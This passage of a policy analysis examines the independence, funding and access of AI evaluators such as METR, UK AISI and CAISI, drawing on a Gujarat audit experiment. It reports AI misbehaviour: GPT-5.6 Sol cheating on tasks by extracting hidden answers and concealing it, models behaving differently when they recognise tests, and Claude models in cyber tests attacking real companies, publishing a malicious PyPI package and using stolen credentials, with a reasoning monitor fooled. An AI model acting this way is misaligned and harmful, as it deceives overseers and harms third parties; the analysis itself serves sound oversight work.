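This is good evidence that a government tester can disclose a serious security problem quickly. It is weaker evidence about how much to publish on an unreleased model's dangerous abilities, because agents had already taken these actions on the public internet. CAISI's reports before June are a more direct precedent for publishing what models can do.

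### Partial disclosure

De Mooy suggests the simplest compromise, a public screen followed by a secret test. Officials could publish a training compute figure or a set of 50 sample tasks, and announce that developers should expect a classified review of any model that exceeds the compute figure or a certain score on the tasks. Northfield could run the sample tasks halfway through training and plan for a possible delay. Some developers would train on the samples, so officials should never rely on the screen to clear a model that they have other reasons to suspect.

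The government could also replace part of the classified test each year and publish the tasks it retires. Outsiders could then check whether last year's test was too easy or contained mistakes. Officials would have to hold back tasks that revealed a flaw still in use, and writing good replacements would take money and skilled staff.

De Mooy wants yearly unclassified statistics on how many models officials reviewed, how long they took and what they decided, plus prompt public notice of any restriction. Suppose the first report shows nine reviews, an average of 22 days and one restriction. Readers would learn whether officials were keeping to the 30-day limit, but not whether they had been right to clear the other eight models. The report would be more useful if it also included the number of cleared models that were later involved in serious incidents. Because there are so few frontier developers,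 even anonymous figures might identify a company, but this matters little for models already on sale.

De Mooy proposes giving Congress unclassified summaries, and requiring that an inspector general or Congress be notified when the reviewing officials fail to report. If the failures continued, the programme would expire unless legislators renewed it. These rules give officials a reason to submit the summaries, but less reason to make them informative. Congress could have GAO auditors with security clearances compare a sample of the summaries with the full classified records.

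## What makes an evaluator independent

People who can't see a classified test have to rely on whoever ran it. Calling the tester independent doesn't settle much, because a tester can be free of a developer's influence and still take instructions from a minister. An outsider can learn more by asking six questions:

- Who pays the evaluator, in money or in kind?
- Who chooses the evaluator?
- Who decides what to test?
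- Who can edit the report or stop its publication?
- Who can end the relationship?
- Does the evaluator also write the standard?

Suppose Northfield hires a small company called Calder to test Osprey's hacking ability. The fee is $400,000, a third of Calder's annual income. The contract limits the work to tasks that Northfield has approved and lets Northfield remove anything it considers confidential from the report. Every number in that report may be right, but Calder's managers know that an alarming result could cost the company that income, and Northfield can remove an embarrassing finding by calling it confidential.

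Most of these questions concern independence from the developer. Independence from the standard-setter also matters, because people who wrote a test are poor judges of its quality. Independence from political leaders matters most when the government already favours or opposes a particular company. An official tester might come under pressure to clear a favoured company's model, or to find fault with the model of a company that is suing the government.

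Evaluators can also face pressure to be alarmist. A non-profit whose donors worry about AI disasters has some reason to find models dangerous, and a government institute may get a bigger budget after a frightening result.

### In-house teams and outside groups

In-house testers depend on the developer for everything, but they also get the model first and know it best, so nobody proposes doing without them. According to the *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the industry body the Frontier Model Forum, in-house teams usually assess a model's capabilities and then its safeguards, and outsiders can confirm or add to that work "where appropriate". In practice, this lets the developer decide when to invite outsiders. A developer can give its in-house testers more freedom by having them report to the board instead of the head of product, but it can still reassign them.

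METR is a non-profit that tests how much AI agents can do by themselves. It says it is funded by donations. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which have also given it access to their models and free usage. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has written that the group is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". She explains that several developers provide free access for research even when METR isn't evaluating their models. A company that disliked a report could withdraw this access without affecting METR's funding.

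METR has given conflicting accounts of whether it accepts gifts from developers' staff. On its donation page, it rules out money given "by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". Barnes described a looser policy, under which METR would accept such gifts as long as they didn't come from senior decision-makers and together made up less than half of its funding. METR may have tightened the rule between the two statements. Under the looser rule, people with a financial interest in the companies could have supplied almost half of METR's budget.

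Donor funding doesn't give an evaluator control over which questions it investigates. In the Hugging Face investigation, for example, METR accepted OpenAI's limits on what it could examine. METR promises to disclose any conflicts of interest it can't remove. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it also says it didn't mean to claim that it provides "meaningful oversight or accountability", a disclaimer that developers rarely have reason to repeat when they cite its work as outside scrutiny.

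Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, faces similar pressures when it works with developers. Brundage and colleagues, who include staff from METR and Apollo, write that developers usually grant non-public access through individually negotiated contracts. Outsiders seldom see the terms, and developers can strongly influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes. An evaluator could fix part of this by printing the relevant clauses at the front of each report.

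### Government testers

Federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, do long-term technical work for US agencies. The Federation of American Scientists points out that their agreements restrict outside work, so the centres don't need developers' money and have no stake in whether a model gets designated. But the centres it names work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. A centre that found the NSA's hacking test badly designed would be criticising part of its main customer.

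UK AISI belongs to a government department, so public money pays for it and ministers control its remit. In February 2025 the government replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security" and shifted its focus towards crime and national security. The institute can't force developers to hand over unreleased models, so a company that resented its findings could stop cooperating. Still, it published an embarrassing account of attacks by its own agents within a week, which suggests its managers have some freedom to release bad news.

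### CAISI's money, leaders and line of command

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement standards. It began under President Biden, when leading companies agreed to share details of their models with it. The Trump administration later renamed it and shifted its emphasis from safety towards standards and innovation, as Stanciuc (2026) recounts in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*.

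CAISI doesn't depend on fees from developers, but it does need their cooperation. Its small budget also makes it harder to compete with them for staff. CAISI has $10 million a year, and Northfield's $400,000 contract with Calder would use up 4 percent of that.

#### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired that person within days, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article relaying The Washington Post, names the director as Collin Burns. The Post's sources said that officials pushed Burns out for having worked at Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration.

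Someone who recently worked at a developer has a conflict of interest in testing its models, and a waiting period is a common remedy. But a neutral rule would apply equally to former OpenAI and Google staff. If the Post's sources were right, the objection was to one company that the administration was fighting, which would be a sign of political control.

The next director, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He resigned in July after about three months, and nobody gave a reason (Collins, 2026, *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*). Mullick (2026) reported in *Indian American Arvind Raman named Trump’s AI safety chief* that Arvind Raman would take over. In November the centre still had no permanent leader, and the head of NIST was also its acting director.

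#### The move towards the White House

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), summarising a report in The Information on 12 October, described a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

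The Associated Press gave a slightly different account on 8 November. Two former officials, who asked for anonymity to protect current staff, said that people at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. An informal arrangement is harder to check than a formal one, because no document shows who may give instructions or change a report. The White House didn't respond to the AP's specific questions about the centre.

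By then the centre had its new name, which includes the president's preferred term for artificial intelligence, "super intelligence", according to ABC News.

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, or tone down CAISI's findings to please the industry. CAISI was never free of politics, since Lutnick is also a political appointee and signed the letter that shut down Fable. Moving its officials under Cairncross reduces its independence further. His office helped decide how OpenAI released GPT-5.6, so testers who thought a release decision was wrong would have to tell someone involved in making it.

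#### The case for being close to the president

Others told the Associated Press that a place nearer to President Trump could bring CAISI prominence and perhaps more money, both of which it could use. Prominence matters because test results have little value if officials decide without seeing them. According to Сизов, the White House launched a programme called Gold Eagle in July to coordinate responses to software vulnerabilities, and CAISI wasn't among the agencies it named. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

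Congress could increase CAISI's budget while leaving it under NIST, and the president's advisers could read its reports without managing the people who write them. If CAISI's prominence depends on the president's interest, it may lose that prominence when the president's attention shifts, and staff who know this have a reason to avoid unwelcome findings.

#### Writing the standards

CAISI also writes guidance on testing, and has released draft best practices for automated benchmarks for public comment (NIST, 2026). It belongs to an international network of government testing bodies, where NIST (2026) said it would "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as sound measurement. That is normal for a Commerce Department agency, but a Chinese developer such as Moonshot might reasonably want a second opinion on CAISI's tests of its models.

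In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science issued guidance for private evaluators, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). The network's members include the United States and Britain, so government testers are helping to write standards for the private groups that might one day check their work.

An evaluator that also sets standards can still be independent. The US car safety regulator both crash-tests cars and sets safety standards, but it publishes its crash data, so a carmaker or a university can challenge its conclusions. Outsiders can similarly challenge CAISI's draft methods, but its findings about particular models have stayed private since June.

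| Evaluator | Independent of the developer? | Independent of the standard-setter? | Independent of political leaders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house team | No | No, the developer writes its own safety framework | Mostly |
| METR | Partly; donors pay, but developers supply access | Partly; it designs tests and advises the EU AI Office | Mostly |
| Federally funded centre | Yes | Doubtful when the NSA sets the standard | Partly |
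| UK AISI | Mostly; public money, but voluntary access | No, it helps to write guidance | No |
| CAISI | Mostly; public money, but voluntary access | No, it helps to write guidance | No, and less so since October |

### An experiment on who pays the auditor

The best evidence that payment affects outside checks comes from factory audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment there with the state's pollution regulator, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

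Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute had hired and paid private auditors to measure their emissions. The rules required auditors to have technical qualifications and get a new certificate every two years, barred them from auditing a plant for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator disqualify those who cheated. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

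The researchers randomly placed about half of 473 plants in a new system, which had four parts:

- **Random assignment.** The researchers drew the auditor for each plant by lot, and the plant had to accept the result.
- **Central payment.** Auditors received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a common pool, whatever they reported.
- **Back-checks.** Engineering colleges made unannounced visits and repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
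- **An accuracy bonus.** In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

Under the old system, 29 percent of readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit for particulates, a harmful kind of air pollution, but 59 percent actually did, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues. The new system cut false passes by 80 percent, to about 6 percent of readings.

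Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants under the new system. So the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest people.

The plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the drop came from water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in over 70 percent of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where the reading was just above it.

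Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so they can't tell how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but they didn't randomise that change. The parts also support one another. If a central fund pays but the plant still chooses its auditor, lenient auditors get more work. An auditor chosen by lottery can still keep the fee and invent the readings if nobody checks them.

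The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that back-checkers might eventually start colluding with auditors. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group also account for part of the measured fall in pollution, so the evidence for that fall is weaker than the evidence on honest reporting.

### What carries over to AI testing

Calder has the same basic incentive as an auditor in Gujarat. Northfield can hire someone else next year, so Calder benefits from a reputation for leniency. Gujarat's experience is also evidence against relying on certificates and limits on repeat work while the company under test still chooses and pays the auditor.

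Random assignment would be harder to copy for AI, because only two or three teams may be able to test a model's knowledge of dangerous pathogens, whereas between 34 and 42 audit firms took part each year in Gujarat. An AI evaluator also needs time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where starting costs are high. A regulator could assign Calder to Northfield for three years without letting Northfield replace it after a bad report.

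Back-checks need the most adaptation. An engineering college could measure the same chemical at the same outlet with the same equipment, but Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that AI models can give different answers to the same input. Two honest teams may therefore get different scores.

Suppose Calder gives Osprey 50 attempts to break into a test network and records 10 successes. A second team repeats the test and records 14. If attempts are independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large more than a third of the time. If each team made 500 attempts and recorded 100 and 140 successes, chance would produce such a gap only about three times in a thousand. A regulator would then have good reason to ask what the teams did differently.

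A different score might still have an innocent explanation, such as a newer version of the model or a longer time limit. To rule these out, the second team would need an unchanged copy of the model and Calder's exact settings. Even then, a matching score would only confirm that Calder had reported its results honestly. If the test was too easy, both teams would get the same misleading result.

The accuracy bonus is even harder to transfer to AI testing. In Gujarat, the auditor whose results came closest to the back-check deserved the most money. But some of the most useful AI testing finds failures that nobody else has found, and a bonus for agreement would penalise it. A prize for finding serious problems that a second team could reproduce would suit this work better.

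Industrial plants in Gujarat knew when the auditor was coming and could clean up for the day. A developer could likewise give evaluators a safer version of its model than its customers get. After release, an evaluator could make the equivalent of a surprise visit by repeating some of the tests through an ordinary customer account without telling the developer.

The results on pollution suggest that honest AI evaluations would change developers' conduct mainly where officials act on the findings. The EU can fine a developer or restrict its model, so a truthful report could have consequences there. In a voluntary US review, Northfield could release Osprey despite the same report, although it would have to consider what happened to Fable.

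### Rules for evaluators

The EU Code of Practice calls for developers to have independent external evaluators test their models with systemic risk, in addition to testing them in-house. These evaluators must have expertise in the risk, experience testing models, suitable information security, and an agreement to protect confidential information. None of these qualifications concerns payment, so whether Calder would be acceptable depends on how the AI Office interprets "independent".

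The Code makes exceptions for a model that is at least as safe as an existing one, and for a developer that searches early but can't find a suitable evaluator. A very strict test of independence could make the second exception common. Barnes has written that METR's recruiting depends partly on its fundraising, because AI companies pay so much. If the few qualified teams all have some tie to a developer, regulators may have to accept disclosed conflicts for a while or pay to train new evaluators.

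Evaluators have also begun to set rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of research organisations, has a standard called AEF-1 with minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. Brundage and colleagues propose several safeguards for audits:

- auditors disclose their financial relationships
- standard contract terms prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor
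- people wait before moving between developers and auditors, in either direction
- auditors choose their own measures of success, and developers may correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

Under these rules, Calder would have to disclose that Northfield supplies a third of its income, and Northfield couldn't restrict Calder to approved tasks. Many of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that could get more business if audits became routine. The paper's proposals would restrict those organisations too, but developers and the public should also have a say in the final standards.

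Brundage and colleagues also want a body to oversee the auditors, with power to withdraw accreditation. Their model is the board that has supervised US financial auditors since a 2002 accounting reform. Duflo and colleagues point out that companies still hired and paid their own auditors after that reform. Although an oversight board could punish Calder for a false report, it would have trouble spotting one that was accurate but too gentle.

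*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, published in Tech Policy Press, proposes that developers pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum bringing its founding members together to provide the first contributions. Calder would then no longer depend on Northfield alone for funding. But the Forum's members are the companies being evaluated, and if they also controlled the fund's grants, they could collectively favour lenient evaluators.

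A regulator could instead collect the money as a levy, much as New York will charge large developers for its supervising office, and assign the evaluators itself. The evaluators would then depend on the regulator, so a separate body would have to do the back-checks.

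## What access evaluators need, and what their tests can show

An evaluator that is independent of the developer can still reach a weak conclusion if it has too little access to the model. Suppose a regulator now pays Calder, the small testing company from the previous section, and Calder controls its own report. Northfield gives Calder an ordinary customer account. Calder asks Osprey 500 times for help breaking into a hospital network, and Osprey refuses every time. The test shows that Osprey refuses such requests but not whether it has the skill to help, so Calder can't predict what someone who stole the weights could do with them.

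### Kinds of access

| Access | What an evaluator can test with it |
|---|---|
| Queries to the finished product | What customers can get from the model, and how well its safeguards resist the tricks the evaluator tries |
| A version with safeguards removed | What the model can do if someone defeats the safeguards |
| Visible reasoning | How the model reached an answer, including whether it cheated |
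| Fine-tuning | Abilities that a little further training brings out |
| Weights | The calculations inside the model |
| Internal documents and staff | Whether the developer follows its own rules, and which models it hasn't mentioned |

A developer can switch off the filters around a model, but refusals come from training. Removing them requires a different version of the model, which developers call "helpful-only". A tester who gets Osprey without its filters may still underestimate what it can do, because the model can still decline a task.

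A model's visible reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text it writes before it answers. Developers often show customers only a summary. If Osprey fails a hacking task, the full text may show that it ran out of time, misread the instructions or chose not to try. But models don't always write down everything that affects their answers.

Fine-tuning matters most for open-weight models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, because anyone with the weights can try to restore the hacking skills that Moonshot tried to leave out.

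An evaluator can have a lot of one kind of access and little of another. Anyone can download an open-weight model and examine every parameter, but the download doesn't include the developer's incident records. By contrast, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who investigated the Hugging Face breach, report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days.

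### How a conclusion weakens

Suppose Calder had all six kinds of access for half a year and concluded: "Osprey can't break into a well-defended hospital network, even without safeguards and after extra training on hacking, and Northfield has no stronger model in use." Each missing kind of access would take something away:

- Without documents and staff, Calder can only repeat Northfield's word that it has no stronger model.
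- Without fine-tuning, the conclusion covers Osprey as it is today and leaves out what a thief could turn it into.
- Without the visible reasoning, Calder can't easily tell a task that Osprey failed from one it didn't seriously attempt.
- Without a version that has no safeguards, "can't" becomes "refused to".

Calder could report only that "Osprey refused our requests during the test", which would be true but would reveal little about how dangerous Osprey is. Northfield's press office could still announce that outside experts had tested Osprey and found no problem.

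Limited access weakens only reassuring conclusions, because a successful break-in proves that the model has the skill, however much access Calder had. Evaluators therefore need deep access mainly to justify concluding that a model lacks a skill.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how far to trust an audit. The costs are their own loose estimates.

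| Level | Time and cost | Main access | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions, reasoning, filters on or off, a few documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | All safeguards removable, samples of training logs, full safety documents, staff interviews | Careless practice and cherry-picked results | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud |
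| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Weights, training data, all relevant staff and decisions | Most concealment | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of cheating |

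The paper recommends level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, it described level 3 as very difficult and level 4 as infeasible.

Higher levels require more checks partly because an accurate audit of a model can still give readers the wrong picture of the company. Northfield might have a second version of Osprey that its own engineers use with fewer restrictions, or might relax a filter the week after Calder leaves. Calder's report would still be accurate about the public version it tested, but readers would be wrong to treat it as a judgment of Northfield as a whole. At level 2, auditors therefore check that the model they tested is the one customers are using.

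Calder's $400,000 fee would pay for a level 1 audit. If CAISI's costs were similar to these estimates, its whole annual budget of $10 million would cover ten audits at level 2, or two for each of the five developers it has agreements with.

Developers' main objection to deeper access is that outside evaluators may leak secrets or lose control of the weights. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from company mergers, in which a closed team examines a rival's confidential files. Evaluators can also work on site or on locked-down computers. Another method is to run the evaluation in a sealed area of a chip, so that neither side sees the other's secrets. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried this, though only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

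A developer may still refuse access. The paper recommends that auditors count an unjustified refusal against the company, as financial auditors do. That seems fair if the auditor has offered a secure way to view the records. If refusals didn't count, a company that withheld its worst records could get a better report than one that shared them.

### The American agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026, CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of developers with such agreements to five. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that the new agreements built on those with Anthropic and OpenAI from August 2024, which CAISI had since renegotiated to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

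The agreements allow testing before and after a model's release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Developers may supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Testing after release lets CAISI try attack methods that nobody had thought of earlier.

The agreements also provide for work in classified settings, where evaluators can test a model against real weaknesses in military or government systems, which they couldn't describe to a private company.

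CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, but an evaluation could be an afternoon of benchmark questions or two months of attacks by specialists. Outsiders would learn far more from a list of the time and access for each one than from the total, even without the results.

### Network attacks by Claude Mythos Preview

UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 and described the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The first tests were "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden data. On the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time. Testers averaged five runs, each limited to 50 million tokens.

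These challenges test one skill at a time, so AISI also built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview had ten attempts with 100 million tokens each. It completed the whole attack three times, which no model had done before, and completed an average of 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

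Mythos Preview failed on a second network, "Cooling Tower", which tests attacks on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the failure is little evidence of how well it could attack the equipment.

AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had a way in. AISI did not extend this conclusion to well-defended networks, because nobody was defending the simulated ones and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. A hospital with an old, unmonitored network therefore has reason to worry about the result, but a bank with security staff on duty overnight can learn less from it.

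Anthropic later gave AISI a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing* reports that this version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones is weak evidence by itself, because two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about 37 percent of the time. The successes on Cooling Tower make a real improvement more likely. A regulator that had tested only the first version would have had an outdated result, even though the model's name hadn't changed.

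### Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI gave METR the finished GPT-5.6 Sol, a version without safeguards, the model's raw reasoning and answers to questions about its risks (METR, 2026). This is roughly what a level 1 audit calls for.

METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR treated cheating. METR detected cheating by this model more often than by any public model it had tested with the same tools. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

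| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR usually counts cheating as failure. This probably understates the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting cheating as success overstates its programming skill. But a test for a regulator worried about hacking should also measure how well the model can find hidden answers in a system that should have protected them.

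METR considered none of the three figures robust. Its earlier evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, in 2025, had produced a more usable estimate of that model's time horizon, 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol wouldn't fully automate AI research. It had no reliable measurement of its own, so it relied on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. The conclusion therefore rests partly on the developer's evidence, though it may well be right. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, although METR says the company's review changed none of METR's conclusions.

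#### What documents add

Neither the AISI report on Mythos Preview nor METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol describes a change that the developer made because of the test. METR's document reviews have a better record of prompting changes. In 2025 it reviewed an unpublished Anthropic report on the risk that the company's models might commit sabotage. METR (2025) says that both Anthropic's report and its own review went through several revisions as a result. Because METR had read the full text, it could also tell the public that Anthropic's redactions were justified on balance.

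The next review was more critical. Anthropic argued in a February 2026 report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. After reading the report and some non-public material, METR (2026) found that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. This finding doesn't mean that the risk was high. A regulator deciding how far to trust Anthropic's next report would still want to know about the gap in the company's argument, which no benchmark could have revealed.

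### DeepSeek's scores and CAISI's

CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, in April 2026. It didn't need an agreement with the developer because it could run the model on rented chips. It used nine benchmarks in five fields and had committed to all nine in advance, so it couldn't drop tests whose results it disliked.

By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI put it about eight months behind. Four of the benchmarks show where the difference comes from:

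| Benchmark | Are the tasks public? | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Yes | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Partly | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench (software) | No | 78% | 60% | 44% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro almost keeps up on the public tests but falls far behind on the others. DeepSeek may have trained the model on public tasks, deliberately or by accident, or chosen to report tests that favored the model. PortBench may also require different skills, since it involves translating whole programs from one programming language into another.

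CAISI used a method from school testing to combine the results into one score per model. The method estimates each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. On this scale, GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 percent of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time.

To make sure it was running the model properly, CAISI first reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA-Diamond. Any evaluator can do the same with little effort. DeepSeek can't reproduce CAISI's PortBench results, because CAISI keeps the tasks private.

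### Two evaluators, one model

Moonshot released Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes tested K3 together and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July. Irregular, a private security company, tested the same model in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

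Both used GLM-5.2, an earlier Chinese open-weight model, as a comparison. In the joint assessment, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on a test of writing software exploits and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11. Irregular also found Kimi K3 to be a clear improvement over GLM-5.2, which had solved none of the challenges in one of Irregular's test suites.

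They also found similar limits to the model's ability. The two institutes tested Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in Google's Chrome browser, and it never ran its own code on the target. The best models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. On Irregular's hardest set, Kimi K3 made progress but had no verified successes.

Two teams with different tasks and tools ranked the models in the same order, which is good evidence that the ranking is right. Kimi K3's exact level is less certain. It completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent.

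The joint assessment also found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Three months later, Moonshot removed cyberattack material from its next model's training, but there is no public evidence that the assessment prompted this.

Judging by the publication date, CAISI's halt on publishing, which began in June, had exceptions. CAISI also released an assessment of GLM-5.2 that it finished on 8 July. Both models are Chinese, so the halt may have applied mainly to American ones.

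Mythos Preview also had more than one evaluator. METR estimated its time horizon on software tasks at 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model*. For hacking, AISI uses a stricter version of the measure, the length of task a model completes 80 percent of the time. Mythos Preview succeeded on every run of AISI's six longest tasks. Neither evaluator could give a reliable upper limit for the model's time horizon. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reviewed the public evidence and noted the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks. AISI's results partly support the sceptics, since GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones three times in ten, the same as the first version of Mythos Preview. But the newer version of Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on both networks.

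### What the tests miss

#### Budgets and tools

AISI's time-horizon tests limit a model to 2.5 million tokens per task and use a simple agent program. AISI chose this limit so that it could compare models over several years, and acknowledges that it understates what models can do. GPT-5.5 solved one of the six longest tasks on only some attempts under the limit, but on every attempt without the limit. Mythos Preview was still improving on the simulated network when it reached a budget of 100 million tokens.

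The software used to run a model during a test also affects its score. CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores, and it suspects the cause is differences in instructions, tools and token budgets. If different teams tested two models, a five-point gap between their scores may not reflect a difference in ability.

A model can also fail by chance. If Osprey fails all ten attempts, its true success rate could still be 26 percent, because a model with that rate would fail all ten about one time in twenty.

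#### Time

The two institutes had a week to test Kimi K3 and ran only some of their tests, partly because of how Moonshot was hosting the model. They estimated its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark, so the result was less precise than their estimates for other models. They published four days before the planned release of the weights, which gave defenders a much more useful warning than a thorough and more accurate report in September would have.

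Short tests are better at finding abilities that evaluators already know how to look for. Calder could run its standard hacking tasks on Osprey in three weeks, but it might need months to discover that Osprey does far better when it writes a plan first. A criminal group could discover the same thing a year after release.

#### Models that recognise tests

A model may detect signs that it is being tested, such as a made-up company name or an unusually tidy network, and behave differently than it would with real users. Good behaviour in the test is then poor evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, and a low score may understate what the model can do. Evaluators can make their tests more realistic or compare the results with records of ordinary use. If they have access to the model's weights, they can also check its internal calculations for signs that it has recognised the test.

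METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and concealment were so obvious, because OpenAI's monitoring caught them. If the next model appears to misbehave less, it may have improved or become better at hiding its misbehavior. METR thinks an ordinary pre-release test can't establish which, because that would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

### When the test does the damage

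OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which Anthropic published on 30 July 2026, reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests built by Irregular. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open.

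In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach the fictional target, so it attacked the real company in four runs and got into a database with several hundred rows of customer and business data. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded the system was real.

In a more elaborate case, Claude Mythos 5 found a document telling a made-up company's staff to install a software package that didn't exist. It wrote a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials stolen from the company to get further into its systems.

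#### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic thought these were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' alignment. It based this view largely on the models' visible reasoning, in which they kept describing the internet as a simulation.

By September, Anthropic's researchers had also restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the test and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model was reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

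This case shows why access matters. An outside evaluator who saw only the visible reasoning would probably have agreed with Anthropic's first explanation. When Anthropic tried an automated monitor that read the reasoning in the Mythos 5 case, the monitor made the same mistake because it judged from the text that nothing real was at stake.

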